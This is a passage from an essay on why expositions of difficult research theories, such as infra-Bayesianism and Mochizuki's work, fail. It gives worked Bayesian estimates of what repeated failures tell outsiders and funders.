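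When a distillation fails because the argument contains an error, readers who have mastered the rest of the argument get stuck at one line, while beginners are lost throughout. The two readers who found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's resampling proof could identify which approximation failed and give numbers for which it failed. Readers of Mochizuki's papers have also converged on a single step, where they have found a missing argument but no counterexample. Readers might also get stuck at one step for a while because it depends on unwritten know-how, but someone who has that know-how can help them past it, whereas an author with a faulty proof can only repeat the proof or change it.

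If a theory has few results, even a good explainer will leave readers unable to say what the theory has achieved, which is easy to mistake for poor teaching. Asking people who already understand the theory the same question shows whether teaching is the problem, since they have no trouble with the exposition. If they can explain every definition and solve every exercise, but answer with more definitions when asked about achievements, a better textbook won't help. They may still be right that results are coming, so it also helps to ask which result they expect next and roughly when.

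### Two failures diagnosed

The 2020 infra-Bayesian sequence probably failed for several reasons. Missing prerequisites may explain why some readers gave up, but not why Demski and Matolcsi struggled. The original exposition was partly to blame, since readers followed Gelb's later introduction well enough to find errors in it. But after three months with a founder, Matolcsi accepted only one of the five results on Kosoy's list as external. Better writing can fix the exposition but not a shortage of results, which requires new theorems. Some have appeared since he made that judgement.

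Soares's distillation of Wentworth's mathematics was left unfinished for a narrower reason, which is that the theorems didn't explain why short summaries are so common. Soares had the background and could question Wentworth for about 36 hours. That may be too short to pick up unwritten know-how, but Wentworth, who presumably had it, agreed that the theory lacked this result. A more skilful explainer would therefore have got stuck at the same point.

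### Does this excuse weak work?

Researchers with a weak theory can always find an innocent reason why its distillation failed, because there are so many. They may even benefit if their work is hard to read. *Research Debt* acknowledges that some researchers want their work to look difficult, especially if it isn't very interesting or nobody can reproduce it. In Olah and Carter's experience, this doesn't motivate most good researchers, who simply find that explaining takes too much time away from new results. The worry is about the researchers it does motivate. But researchers with working lasers were secretive too. One told Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Obscurity is therefore poor evidence that a theory is weak, though outsiders don't have to reward it.

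Each innocent explanation for the failure implies a remedy that the authors can name. If they blame the explainer, they can suggest a better one. If readers lack prerequisites, they can name a textbook, and if the theory depends on unwritten know-how, they can invite someone to visit for a few months. If capable readers still fail after getting the remedy, the authors can no longer use that explanation, and they deserve less patience with each new one they offer.

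The opposite complaint is that such demands are unfair to deep work, which takes a long time to absorb. A commenter under Demski's advertisement guessed that if infra-Bayesianism was as important as Judea Pearl's causal graphs, it would take decades to become widely known, as Pearl's ideas had. But an outsider needs to see much less than widespread awareness. A few people were extending Pearl's ideas long before most scientists had heard of them. Pearl published his main book on reasoning with such graphs in 1988, and by 1993 three philosophers at Carnegie Mellon, Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, had published a book of their own methods for using the graphs to infer causes from data. Also, most theories that are obscure after five years are still obscure after thirty, but people don't cite those as examples.

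No one has to demand that the whole theory be easy. Very few people can follow Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but he could state what he had proved in one line. Another of Demski's commenters asked for a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that would give the main insight and leave some details informal. The commenter pointed out that people can grasp the main idea of logical induction, which is also very technical, from a short version or a talk. Such a demand is easy to meet for a deep theory that has answered an older question. It is harder to meet for a theory that expects to produce only internal results for years, though a funder can still support such a theory as a bet on its authors.

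### What outsiders can infer

A single failed explanation should change an outsider's mind only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that there is a 50% chance that a theory has content people can learn to use. If it has none, every attempt to teach its use will fail. If it has some, suppose that attempts still fail 60% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the theory has usable content is

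(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%.

How much we learn from further failures depends on whether they have a common cause. The middle column of the table covers the case where attempts to distill a usable theory fail independently of one another. The last column covers the case where half of all usable theories have an obstacle, such as unwritten know-how, that makes every attempt fail, while attempts on the other half fail 20% of the time. In both cases, a single attempt on a usable theory has a 60% chance of failing.

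| Failed attempts | Usable content, if failures are independent | Usable content, if half of usable theories share an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 33.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 33.3% |

If the learners share an obstacle, the outsider learns almost nothing from seven more failures after the third. Suppose the fourth learner instead spends several months with an experienced user, which removes the obstacle and leaves only the ordinary one-in-five chance of failure. If this learner also fails, the probability falls from 33.5% to about 9%. So one attempt that removes a likely excuse for failure is more informative than any number of repeated attempts that don't. Project LANA made this kind of attempt when it tried to learn Mochizuki's theory from one of his colleagues. By contrast, if five students of the same mentor all work from the same posts and fail, their failures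 count as little more than one.

If a later distillation succeeds, and its learners can solve new problems that somebody else marks, the theory has usable content despite the earlier failures. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) describes Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating piece of sapphire loses its energy. Western scientists did not manage to repeat the measurements until twenty years later, and anyone who had dismissed the results in the meantime would have been wrong. Collins blames the delay partly on missing tacit knowledge.

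The outsider should then ask what changed before the success. If only the explainer changed, the earlier texts were at fault. If the learners visited somebody who used the theory, they may have picked up know-how that the next reader will lack, and the theory still depends on a few people. If the authors repaired the theory, the people who failed earlier may have been right about the old version. Sometimes only the standard has changed. Readers who once failed because they couldn't calculate anything are now counted as successful for paraphrasing the idea, though they would still fail the original test.

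A student choosing a field has a further reason to ask about contact with experienced users, because someone who cannot work with them will probably fail to learn a theory that depends on unwritten know-how, however good the theory is. If three readers with the right training fail without such help, a student who would also lack it has a good reason to choose something else, but a funder has little reason to reject the theory.

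A funder can pay to remove some of the obstacles, but should start with the cheapest check, which is asking two or three people who know the theory well, separately, to name one result that answers a question people were asking before the theory existed. If they agree on one, it may be worth paying for a better explainer or a long visit to see whether outsiders can learn to use the method behind it. If they can't name any, the money would probably be better spent on someone trying to prove one.
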